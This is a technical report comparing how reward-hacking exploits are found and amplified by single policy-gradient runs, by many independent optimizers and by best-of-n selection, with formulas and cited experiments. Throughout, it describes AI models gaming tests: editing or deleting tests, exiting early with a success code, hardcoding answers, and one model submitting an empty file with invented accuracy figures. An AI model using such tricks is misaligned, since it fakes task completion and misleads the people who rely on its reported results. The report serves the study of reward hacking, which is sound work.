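# Reward exploits found by many independent optimizers and by a single policy-gradient run

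## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reward hacking is the pursuit of a high score in ways that defeat the score's purpose. It can arise wherever something searches for high scores, including a machine-learning system in training, contestants on a leaderboard, and website owners who want to rank higher in search results. This report calls anything that searches this way an optimizer, and a trick that raises the score without serving its purpose an exploit. Research has mostly studied one optimizer at a time. However, many scores are pursued by many optimizers, which may not find the same exploits as a single training run, or equally harmful ones.

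One programming task is to write a function that counts the integers between two bounds that are divisible by k and have equally many even and odd digits. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the two such integers are 12 and 18. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a set of coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests, changes the test's expected answer from 2 to 3. A correct function fails the changed test, so passing it requires cheating.

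Suppose one language model works on this task under reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the scores of its own attempts. The model writes a batch of functions, the test runs them, and the training step makes the ones that passed more likely in the next batch. If one function contains a line that returns 3 for exactly the inputs 10, 20 and 3, most functions in later batches can soon contain that line.

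Suppose instead that each of a hundred teams builds a code-writing program without seeing the others' work. One program edits the test file. Another returns an object that Python treats as equal to everything. A third counts how many times the test has called it and changes its answer on the right call. Zhong and colleagues found all these tricks, along with the special-cased input, when they ran eight language models on their faulty tests. Groups of this size also exist in practice. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) collected 134 public submissions that were run against the same tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs.

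### Score, true objective and exploit

The score in this case is the test result, pass or fail. The true objective is what the designers of the score wanted, a function that counts correctly. The score and the true objective also differ in less artificial settings. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes training environments in which a coding agent has to repair a bug in a real code repository and is scored by hidden tests, but passing those tests only approximates a correct repair. Known exploits in such environments include deleting tests and exiting early with a success status.

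Counting exploits requires a second measurement that plays no part in the optimization. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used two evaluators. The leaky one supplied the reward and loaded files written by the model, so a submission could interfere with its own grading. The strict one, used only for auditing, called the function directly in an isolated process and compared the outputs. The researchers counted a submission as an exploit if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. They needed both the code check and the strict evaluator because a correct program can contain an unused trick, and a strict evaluator can reject a program for unrelated reasons.

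Formal definitions usually deal with whole policies. A policy is the rule by which a learner picks its actions; for a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to a prompt. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true objective. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if the score or the true objective is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking when it does worse on the true objective than a base policy, such as typical human driving. By that standard, a model that cheats on a tenth of its tasks and improves on the rest may not be reward hacking. A comparison of search methods has to count exploits, so it needs a smaller unit, the single behaviour.

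### Policy gradients and population search

One sampled attempt at a task, with its score, is a rollout. A policy-gradient method draws a batch of rollouts and shifts the model's weights θ so as to raise the expected score J. For a language model that gives response y to prompt x and receives one score R(y) for it, the formula that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives comes down to

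∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the current weights and b is a baseline, in the simplest case the average score of the batch. If one function out of eight passes the test, the average is 1/8. The passing function then gets a weight of 7/8, which makes it more probable, and each failing one gets −1/8. How the function passed does not enter the formula.

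Some tasks, such as writing a good summary, have no test. For these, designers often train a reward model, a second model that takes an output and returns a number, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Like any other score, a reward model can be exploited. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the true objective measurable in this setting by using a large reward model in place of the human judges and training smaller ones to imitate it.

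The KL divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), is the usual measure of how far optimization has moved a policy π from its starting point π₀. The sum is over all responses y and is measured in nats. If a model first gave some response 1% of the time and now always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Population search, another way to reach a high score, keeps many candidates, scores them all, drops the weak ones and varies the survivors, either by making small random changes (mutation) or by combining two of them (crossover). The candidates can be programs, prompts or the weights of a neural network.

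### Coverage and severity

Whether many optimizers find "different or worse" exploits is two questions. The first, whether the exploits are different, is about coverage, the share of a score's exploits that a search has found. If optimizer i finds the set Fᵢ, and E is the set of all the score's exploits, then N optimizers together have a coverage of |F₁ ∪ … ∪ F_N| / |E|. Duplicates don't increase coverage, so if a hundred teams' programs all edit the test file and find no other exploit, their combined coverage is the same as one team's.

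In Rajan's audit, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write patches for 49 SWE-bench tasks that would pass the tests but behave differently from the correct fix. Three independent runs succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks, and on 35 tasks between them, so each run alone reached about four fifths of the combined total. (This counts tasks with at least one exploit, which is coarser than counting exploits.) The 35 is a lower bound on E, since a fourth run might add to it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for an unknown total by using a fixed list of known loopholes, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. They took real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers had later closed, restored the old wording, and measured what share of the closed loopholes a search would rediscover.

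An exploit's severity is the loss in the true objective that it causes at a given score, and "worse" here means more severe. The function with the special-cased input passes the tests and still counts correctly on every other input. A submission that ends the test run early with a success code, one of the tricks in Hu and colleagues' study, also passes but need not contain a working function. Rajan found a similar range of severity in patches that had passed their tests and gone into a model's training data. One loaded 400 of the 589 components it should have, and another dropped the encryption and signature checks from a login service.

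The words "at a given score" matter because a stronger optimizer reaches higher scores, and its outputs may be worse only because it optimized further. KL divergence cannot correct for this. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL for the same amount of optimization. A policy can also increase its KL without changing the score or the true objective. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true objective against the score instead, the two methods looked far more alike, including during overoptimization, when the true objective falls while the score still rises. Some published severity figures measure something else. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a language model to rate the severity of each strategy from 1 to 4.

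### The equal-budget rule

The difference between the 35 and 28 tasks in Rajan may only reflect the number of attempts. Three runs make three times as many attempts as one, and a single run of triple length might also have reached 35.

If every attempt has the same probability p of finding a given exploit, then B attempts find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B. When p is one in a thousand, one optimizer with 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of finding the exploit. A hundred optimizers with 100 attempts each have a 99.995% chance, but so does one optimizer with 10,000 attempts. The chance depends only on the total number of attempts, so a fair comparison fixes that total and varies how it is divided among optimizers. Any remaining difference must come from differences in p, which can vary between optimizers or change as scores come in. The change in p as scores come in is due to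 adaptivity, the dependence of later attempts on the scores of earlier ones, which a policy gradient has and best-of-n sampling lacks.

Liu and colleagues followed the rule, giving their best-of-n, prompting and population-search baselines each as many rollouts as reinforcement learning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) also followed it in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, giving a form of population search and two policy-gradient methods the same number of scored training samples. But the totals were still not quite equal, because they first tried a small grid of settings for each policy-gradient experiment and kept the best, while the population method ran with one fixed setting throughout. Those trials were scored attempts too, and picking the best of several runs is itself a form of selection on the score.

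The budget could also be measured in computing time, which can rank methods differently. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much data as a reinforcement-learning method to match it on most of their video games, but only about a third of the computation. Scored attempts are a better unit for studying exploits, because only a scored attempt can reveal that a trick works. Outside the laboratory, however, nobody can hold the number of attempts fixed. When thousands of people try to exploit one score, the number of attempts rises with the number of optimizers, and evidence from such cases has to account for that.

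### Number, diversity and shared information

"Many independent and diverse optimizers" bundles three properties that can vary separately. The number of optimizers is the plainest.

Diversity is how much optimizers differ in their chance of finding a given exploit. Language models differ in this way. On one version of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four tricks in more than 14% of their cheating cases, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Hu and colleagues also found differences after training models with an identical reward. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test run early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly planted a configuration file that changed failures to passes in the test report. A hundred copies of any one of these models would therefore be many optimizers with little diversity.

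Shared information is whatever one optimizer can see of another's attempts and scores, and optimizers are independent only if they see none of it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied shared information while keeping the model's weights fixed. Agents worked on tasks from ImpossibleBench, and 7% of them cheated when alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated if the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% if it showed only honest work. When agents share this much, a team begins to resemble a single adaptive search, because one agent's success changes what all the others try next.

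The table compares six cases on these properties. One case is Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. It shows a public leaderboard during each contest and bases the final ranking on data it holds back. In the web case, the optimizers are site owners and the score is a page's rank in a search engine.

| Case | Number of optimizers | Diversity | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy-gradient run | One | None between optimizers; rollouts differ by chance | All scores feed one set of weights |
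| Several runs with different random seeds | A few | Low: same model, data and method | None |
| Evolution strategy | One, with tens to thousands of temporary copies | Low: random noise around one centre | All scores feed one set of weights |
| Kaggle competition | Up to thousands of contestants | High, though many use the same tools | Leaderboard scores, and whatever contestants publish |
| The web | Very many site owners | High | Rankings and pages are open to all |
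| Team of agents with a shared log | A few to hundreds | Low if all run the same model | Full solutions, often with their results |

The evolution strategy is the case that readers most easily miscount, because its literature speaks of a population. In the version that Salimans and colleagues used, there is one central set of weights θ. Each step draws n random noise vectors ε₁ … εₙ, adds each to θ at a small scale σ, and scores the n slightly different copies. Then it makes one combined update,

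θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ,

where Fᵢ is the score of copy i and α is the step size. The copies vanish, and the next step starts from the new centre. Salimans and colleagues spread this work over as many as 1,440 parallel workers (processes that run at the same time), which had to exchange nothing but scores, since each worker could reconstruct the others' noise. Qiu and colleagues managed with 30 copies for models of up to eight billion weights.

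Thirty copies are thus a population inside one optimizer. If one copy finds an exploit, it contributes only one of the thirty terms in the average, and the exploit lasts only if the centre moves far enough towards it. Thirty independent optimizers would each keep their own weights, so the one that found the exploit could go on using it regardless of the other twenty-nine. Evolution strategies can still search broadly. Salimans and colleagues used them to train simulated humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, gaits they never saw with the policy-gradient method they used for comparison. But that result is evidence about how noise in the weights compares with noise in the actions. It doesn't show what many separate optimizers would have found.

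## How one policy-gradient run finds and amplifies an exploit

A policy-gradient run has one set of weights and samples all its rollouts from them, so there are no separate copies of the model that could each retain a different exploit. An exploit can dominate the run only if it appears by chance in some rollout and the updates then make it more common.

### One training step

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method for language models. It compares each response with a group of responses to the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, describe how it subtracts the group's average from a response's score rᵢ and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, takes the place of R(y) − b in the earlier formula:

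Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

In the earlier example, where one function out of eight passes, the passing function gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven pass, each passing function gets only 0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the weights. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed scoring, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

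An exploit therefore gains most on prompts where honest attempts usually fail. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, measured this by training a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging whether each answer was correct. Some judges of this kind accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. On problems that the starting model rarely solved, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. The study also compared twelve pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair used the same judge and starting model, but one trained on hard problems and the other on easy ones. In seven pairs, only the run on hard problems began to exploit the judge, and in no pair did only the run on easy problems do so.

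### An exploit must first turn up in a rollout

An update can reinforce only behaviour that the policy has already sampled. If an exploit has probability p per rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in S rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^S. With 64,000 rollouts (250 steps of 256), this chance is about 6% when p is one in a million and 99.8% when p is one in ten thousand. The formula is only approximate, because updates that reward other behaviours can change p before the exploit first appears.

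A policy-gradient run rarely amplifies an exploit that has appeared only once. Lyu and colleagues' starting model produced one of 14 known exploit patterns in 19 of 174,760 responses. They trained it without any preparation against a judge that accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems. The patterns appeared five times in 76,800 rollouts, and the model never learned to exploit the judge.

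Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the fine-tuning data to get any exploitation, and they varied the dose. They then measured how often the fine-tuned model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation emerged, the first pattern to increase sharply was the one with the highest product of these two rates. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and the model's production rate alone in two. With the same judge, models fine-tuned on different doses started with different exploits. The first exploit a run finds therefore depends on both how often the starting policy produces each pattern and the flaws in the score.

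Those habits are hard to measure when an exploit is rare. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI researchers tried to measure them by starting the model off with reasoning that tends to lead to an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to reason that way unprompted. Early in training, their estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

### How fast its probability grows

In the simplest case, a policy chooses an exploit with probability p and an honest attempt with probability 1 − p. A softmax policy gives each option a number called a logit, a for the exploit and b for the honest attempt, and sets p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). If the exploit scores D more than the honest attempt on average, the expected score is pD plus a constant.

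Raising a by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, and raising b lowers p equally. Gradient ascent therefore raises a at the rate D p(1 − p) and lowers b at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at 2D p(1 − p). A change in the gap changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), which gives

dp/dt = 2D p²(1 − p)².

For a rare exploit, p enters this equation twice. The exploit makes up only a small part of the batch, so its logit changes slowly, and a given change in the logit hardly changes a small probability.

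The natural gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change. This cancels one of the two factors. The gap now widens at the constant rate D, and

dp/dt = D p(1 − p).

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary biologists use to model how a type spreads when its fitness exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) bases a learning rule for neural networks on this link between policy gradients and the replicator equation.

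Take an exploit that starts at p = 0.001, with D = 1. Under the replicator equation, ln(p/(1 − p)) rises steadily from −6.9 and reaches zero, where p is one half, after about 7 time units. Under the plain gradient, the time needed is

[1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / 2D,

or about 506 units. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a third law, which Rad and colleagues derive up to a constant. If the exploit always scores 1 and the honest attempt always 0, the exponent is 3/2, between the other two.

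| Update | Growth of p | Time from 0.001 to one half | Time from one in a million to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | D p(1 − p) | 7 | 14 |
| Gradient divided by standard deviation | 2[p(1 − p)]^(3/2) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Plain gradient | 2D p²(1 − p)² | 506 | 500,000 |

Each method has its own step size, so the waiting times are only comparable within a row. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer doubles the waiting time under the natural gradient and multiplies it by about a thousand under the plain gradient.

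Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, but their runs behaved like the last row. Halving a pattern's starting rate of accepted responses roughly doubled the number of steps before exploitation set in. A likely reason is that the judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems from the start, so the exploit hardly affected the standard deviation while it was rare.

All three laws assume that D is positive, which is often false. Lyu and colleagues expected a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time to become more common, but it stayed flat. The judge was accepting 26% of the model's ordinary output. Rad and colleagues prove that if a checker accepts all wrong answers at one rate and all correct answers at a higher rate, wrong answers die out, however noisy the checker is. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that wrong answers did not take over in three families of models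 trained on naturally leaky tests, as this result predicts. But a deliberate exploit can pass far more often than the average wrong answer. If it passes nearly every time on a problem that the model can't solve, its D is close to 1.

### Selection among rollouts that share weights

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the share of a population following a strategy in the replicator equation corresponds to the probability that a single policy picks that strategy. A single policy-gradient run therefore already selects over a population of rollouts.

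Unlike an organism, which passes its traits only to its own descendants, a successful rollout changes the weights behind every later rollout, on every prompt. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) models this effect with data from 325 training runs on programming problems. In its simulator, a rewarded exploit on one problem can raise the probability of exploits on all the others. After being fitted to ten runs of a small model, the simulator predicted when exploits would make up half of a larger model's rollouts, missing the median by 11% on average. Exploits spread most strongly from problems where the model returned fixed answers or took a crude shortcut, though these weren't the most frequent failures.

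An exploit learned on one problem can also transfer only weakly to others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less reward hacking than the group had expected. The researchers suspected that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize reward hacking from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen 3 models, but they left the same loophole open on every problem in a run, so each success could reinforce the same exploit. That may explain why the results differed.

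Chance also affects when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training set-ups ten times. When they used five of the runs to predict the median onset in the other five, the error averaged 24%. A higher initial rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset, because onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who predicted which of several exploits would come first within a run.

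### Why one exploit tends to crowd out the rest

Suppose a policy chooses among one honest option that scores 0 and two exploits that each score 1, and the exploits start at 0.2% and 0.1% of output. Under the natural gradient, both exploits grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at two to one. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the plain gradient does not preserve such ratios. The exploit that starts out more common appears in more rollouts, so its logit rises faster even though both score the same, and this makes it more common still. Solving the equations for this example gives a ratio of about 17 to one when exploits make up half of all output, and about 158 to one when they make up 99%.

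If neither exploit has a head start, chance can put one ahead. Rad and colleagues compare the randomness of small groups of rollouts to genetic drift, the random change in a gene's frequency in a small population. Two runs with identical settings could therefore settle on different exploits.

Researchers track this narrowing with policy entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. At each position it is −Σ π(a) log π(a), summed over the possible tokens a. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), entropy often falls rapidly when language models train on automatically checked answers, which is called entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports theoretical work that traces most of the fall to tokens that are already probable and have a high advantage. This is the same feedback as in the two-exploit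 example. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) says that less varied output gives the model less to learn from in later updates. One measurable sign of lost variety is that training mainly raises the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt, while the share it solves given many attempts can shrink (Yue and colleagues, 2025, cited by Rad and colleagues).

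The exploit that takes off first can later be replaced by another. In one set of four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, and the one that the model produced more often took off first. In three of the runs, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted this second pattern more often, which decided the outcome once the first pattern filled most of each group and set the average reward. In the fourth run, the model had stopped producing the second pattern by then, so the first one stayed. In on-policy training, the current policy generates all the rollouts, so training cannot return to a pattern that the policy no longer samples.

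Exploits that are displaced by another during a run are still flaws in the score. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the exploit that had come first. In both, another exploit took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. A developer who inspects one finished run and fixes the exploit found there may therefore have found only the first of several.

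### What prior knowledge of exploits changes

Pre-training, fine-tuning examples and the prompt can all raise p before the first update. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tested how much this matters. In its task, a model must write a formula that uses each of several given numbers once and equals a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and can rewrite both. Passing the test earns the reward. A separate check of the arithmetic against the original problem measures the true objective.

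Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats. The models' cheating rates were still near zero after fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the rates for two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, peaked at 80–90%. When they repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples, its cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

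Prior knowledge was not always sufficient. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after seeing the cheating examples.

The examples also appear to have influenced which exploit each model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, removed the check from the test file in almost every case of cheating. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach when it cheated. Because the models also differ in size, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the examples.

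MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, told a model about three exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training data. They then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, on tasks where the exploits worked. The model learned to use them and afterwards also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

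In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models and the same three exploits: an object that equals everything, an early exit with a success code, and a configuration file that changes the test report. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most settings. When the models learned about the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models never did. The documents made the models more likely to mention the exploits when asked about reward hacking, but before reinforcement learning the models almost never used them unprompted. No model learned to cheat from the documents alone until the researchers enlarged the groups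 of rollouts and loosened a limit on updates. The updates can reinforce an exploit only if the model samples it, so knowing about it is not enough. The misbehaviour in unrelated evaluations was less consistent than in the original experiment.

### What a KL penalty changes

Many training set-ups subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, from the score. In the two-option case, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

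p/(1 − p) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] · e^(D/β),

where p₀ is the exploit's starting probability. The penalty thus limits how far training can multiply the odds of an exploit. If p₀ is 0.001 and D is 1, the exploit stays below one half only when β is above about 0.145. With β = 0.02 the odds can grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, which is no practical limit.

Golechha and colleagues' results roughly fit this, though they scaled their scores differently. They tried β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02 with the exploits described in the prompt. Models learned to cheat faster at lower values, but every model learned to cheat at two or more of the three values. In comparisons on two Olmo models, the run with β = 0.02 also had more cases where the model wrote reasoning about an honest solution but submitted code that cheated. A penalty large enough to stop a rare exploit would also hold back rare honest solutions, because its formula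 does not depend on how a response earned its score.

### Exploits beyond the task that rewarded them

Because all rollouts share weights, a habit learned on one task can appear on another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during training, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

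A model that settled on one exploit in training can use a different one when the task changes. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and let the models see some of the tests. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% after. The model cheated by writing the expected answers into the code, whereas in the original task it had removed the check.

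In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared finished models on tasks that all had honest solutions, such as processing data and reconstructing damaged files. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pre-training, but DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 mainly on examples and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap was similar in all four task families.

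The kinds of exploit also differed. V3 mostly read answers from files that lay next to the task, while R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. In one case where it was supposed to train a machine-learning model, R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission, worked out that the program never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Thaman calls the comparison observational because all of the two models' training after the shared stage differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

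## What selecting the best of many results adds to the pressure on a score

People who train many models on one score usually keep only the run that scores highest. This choice optimizes the score once more after training has ended, and it can favour exploits even if none of the runs was designed to find them.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a run's score is the sum of its true value and an error. The error may be luck, such as an easy draw of test questions, or a flaw in the score that happens to benefit the run. If the errors average zero over all runs, the top run's score is still too high on average, because a positive error helps a run reach the top.

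Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

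Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Part of the excess built up over the rounds because the loops reused the same questions.

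A second measurement can correct for luck. Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported gain by scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions. Fresh questions don't correct for a flaw in the scoring, because a program that ends the test run early with a success code will pass new tests as easily as old ones.

Selecting the best result can make a rare exploit the likely outcome. If each run has a 1% chance of finding an exploit that beats every honest score, the best of 100 independent runs has about a 63% chance of having one.

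### How far selection can move the result

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest model of this choice, and its KL divergence has an exact formula when no two results tie. Let u be the share of all possible results that score below a given one. For a random result, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n results falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from a random result is therefore

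KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The results can be single responses or whole training runs. By the formula, keeping the best of 100 runs moves the outcome at most about 3.6 nats from a randomly picked run, in addition to whatever each run's own training did. Every tenfold increase in the number of runs adds only about 2.3 nats, because the pressure from selection grows with the logarithm of that number.

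The density n uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so selecting the best of n results can make any result at most n times as probable as before. An exploit that occurs in one run in 10,000 will therefore occur in the best of 100 runs at most 1% of the time. A policy-gradient run has no such limit. If it turns a one-in-a-million response into the one it always gives, its KL divergence from the starting policy is 13.8 nats, and best-of-n would need about 2.7 million candidates to reach the same divergence.

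The formula gives only an upper limit when results can tie or repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) corrected earlier work that had treated it as exact. In its example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. However many times the model answers, choosing the better answer moves it at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when each result is so improbable that the n results rarely include a repeat, as with long texts.

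Pass-or-fail tests usually produce ties. Suppose 2% of runs pass honestly and 1% pass through an exploit. All passing runs have the same score, so choosing among them is random and picks an exploit a third of the time. The KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/0.03), about 3.5 nats. More runs make it more likely that at least one passes, but they don't make a passing winner more likely to be an exploit.

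### Normal errors

When scores vary continuously, the outcome depends on how the true values and errors are distributed. Suppose both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of each other. The score then has a variance of 2. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 2.51 × √2 = 3.5. For normal variables, the expected true value at a given score s is

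E[true value | s] = s · Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)),

which here is half the score. The best of 100 runs scores about 3.5 and is truly worth about 1.8.

| Number of runs | KL from a random run (nats) | Average best score | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 raises both the true value and the error of the winner by only about half. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives a more general limit on the error. If the errors of n candidates have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the winner's score overstates its true value by at most s√(2 ln n) on average, whatever the candidates' true values. This limit is 3.0s for 100 candidates and 4.3s for 10,000.

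The winner gains less true value when the candidates hardly differ in quality, as may happen with runs that differ only in their random seeds. If the true values had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the best of 100 would score 2.6 but have a true value of only 0.24. Hu and Tang found a similar pattern when they selected on 16 questions, where the winner's real advantage over the average of its round was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

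Selection also adds more error when the optimizers make different errors, because an error that all runs share does not affect their ranking. If half the error variance in the table's example were common to all runs, selecting the best of 100 would add 2.0 in true value and only 1.0 in error. Selection cannot remove the shared error, since it is present in every run.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the table, the winner's true value keeps rising with the number of runs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this happens depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become improbable. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. They considered keeping every result whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and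 its tail falls fast enough, the expected true value rises without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, much heavier than the true value's, the expected true value returns to the average of an unselected result. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

If the true value and the error are both normal with variance 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. High scores therefore come from results that are both good and lucky. Now suppose the true value is still normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The error exceeds 10 in one result in a thousand, while the true value exceeds 5 in about three in ten million. Nearly every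 score of 10 or more then comes from an ordinary result with a huge error.

With this error, the best of 10,000 results scores about 29 on average, but its true value is only about 0.17. The best of a million results scores about 135 and has a true value of 0.04. The variance of the error is 0.75, less than in the normal example, so you can't tell from the variance alone whether selection is safe.

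Heavy tails may be more dangerous under reinforcement learning than under selection. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence stays close to zero. That policy gives responses with enormous scoring errors slightly more often, so a KL penalty hardly restrains it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives that the best-of-n score rises at most like (ln n)^(1/θ) when the probability of a score above x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ), which is a heavy tail if θ is below 1. With such a tail, best-of-n therefore can't reach arbitrarily high scores while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

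Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, analysed best-of-n selection when true values have an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first and later falls back to the average. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the true value had already started to fall under the heaviest-tailed error distributions, but it was still rising under one with only slightly heavier tails than the normal. A test with a few hundred candidates therefore can't show that selecting from many more is safe.

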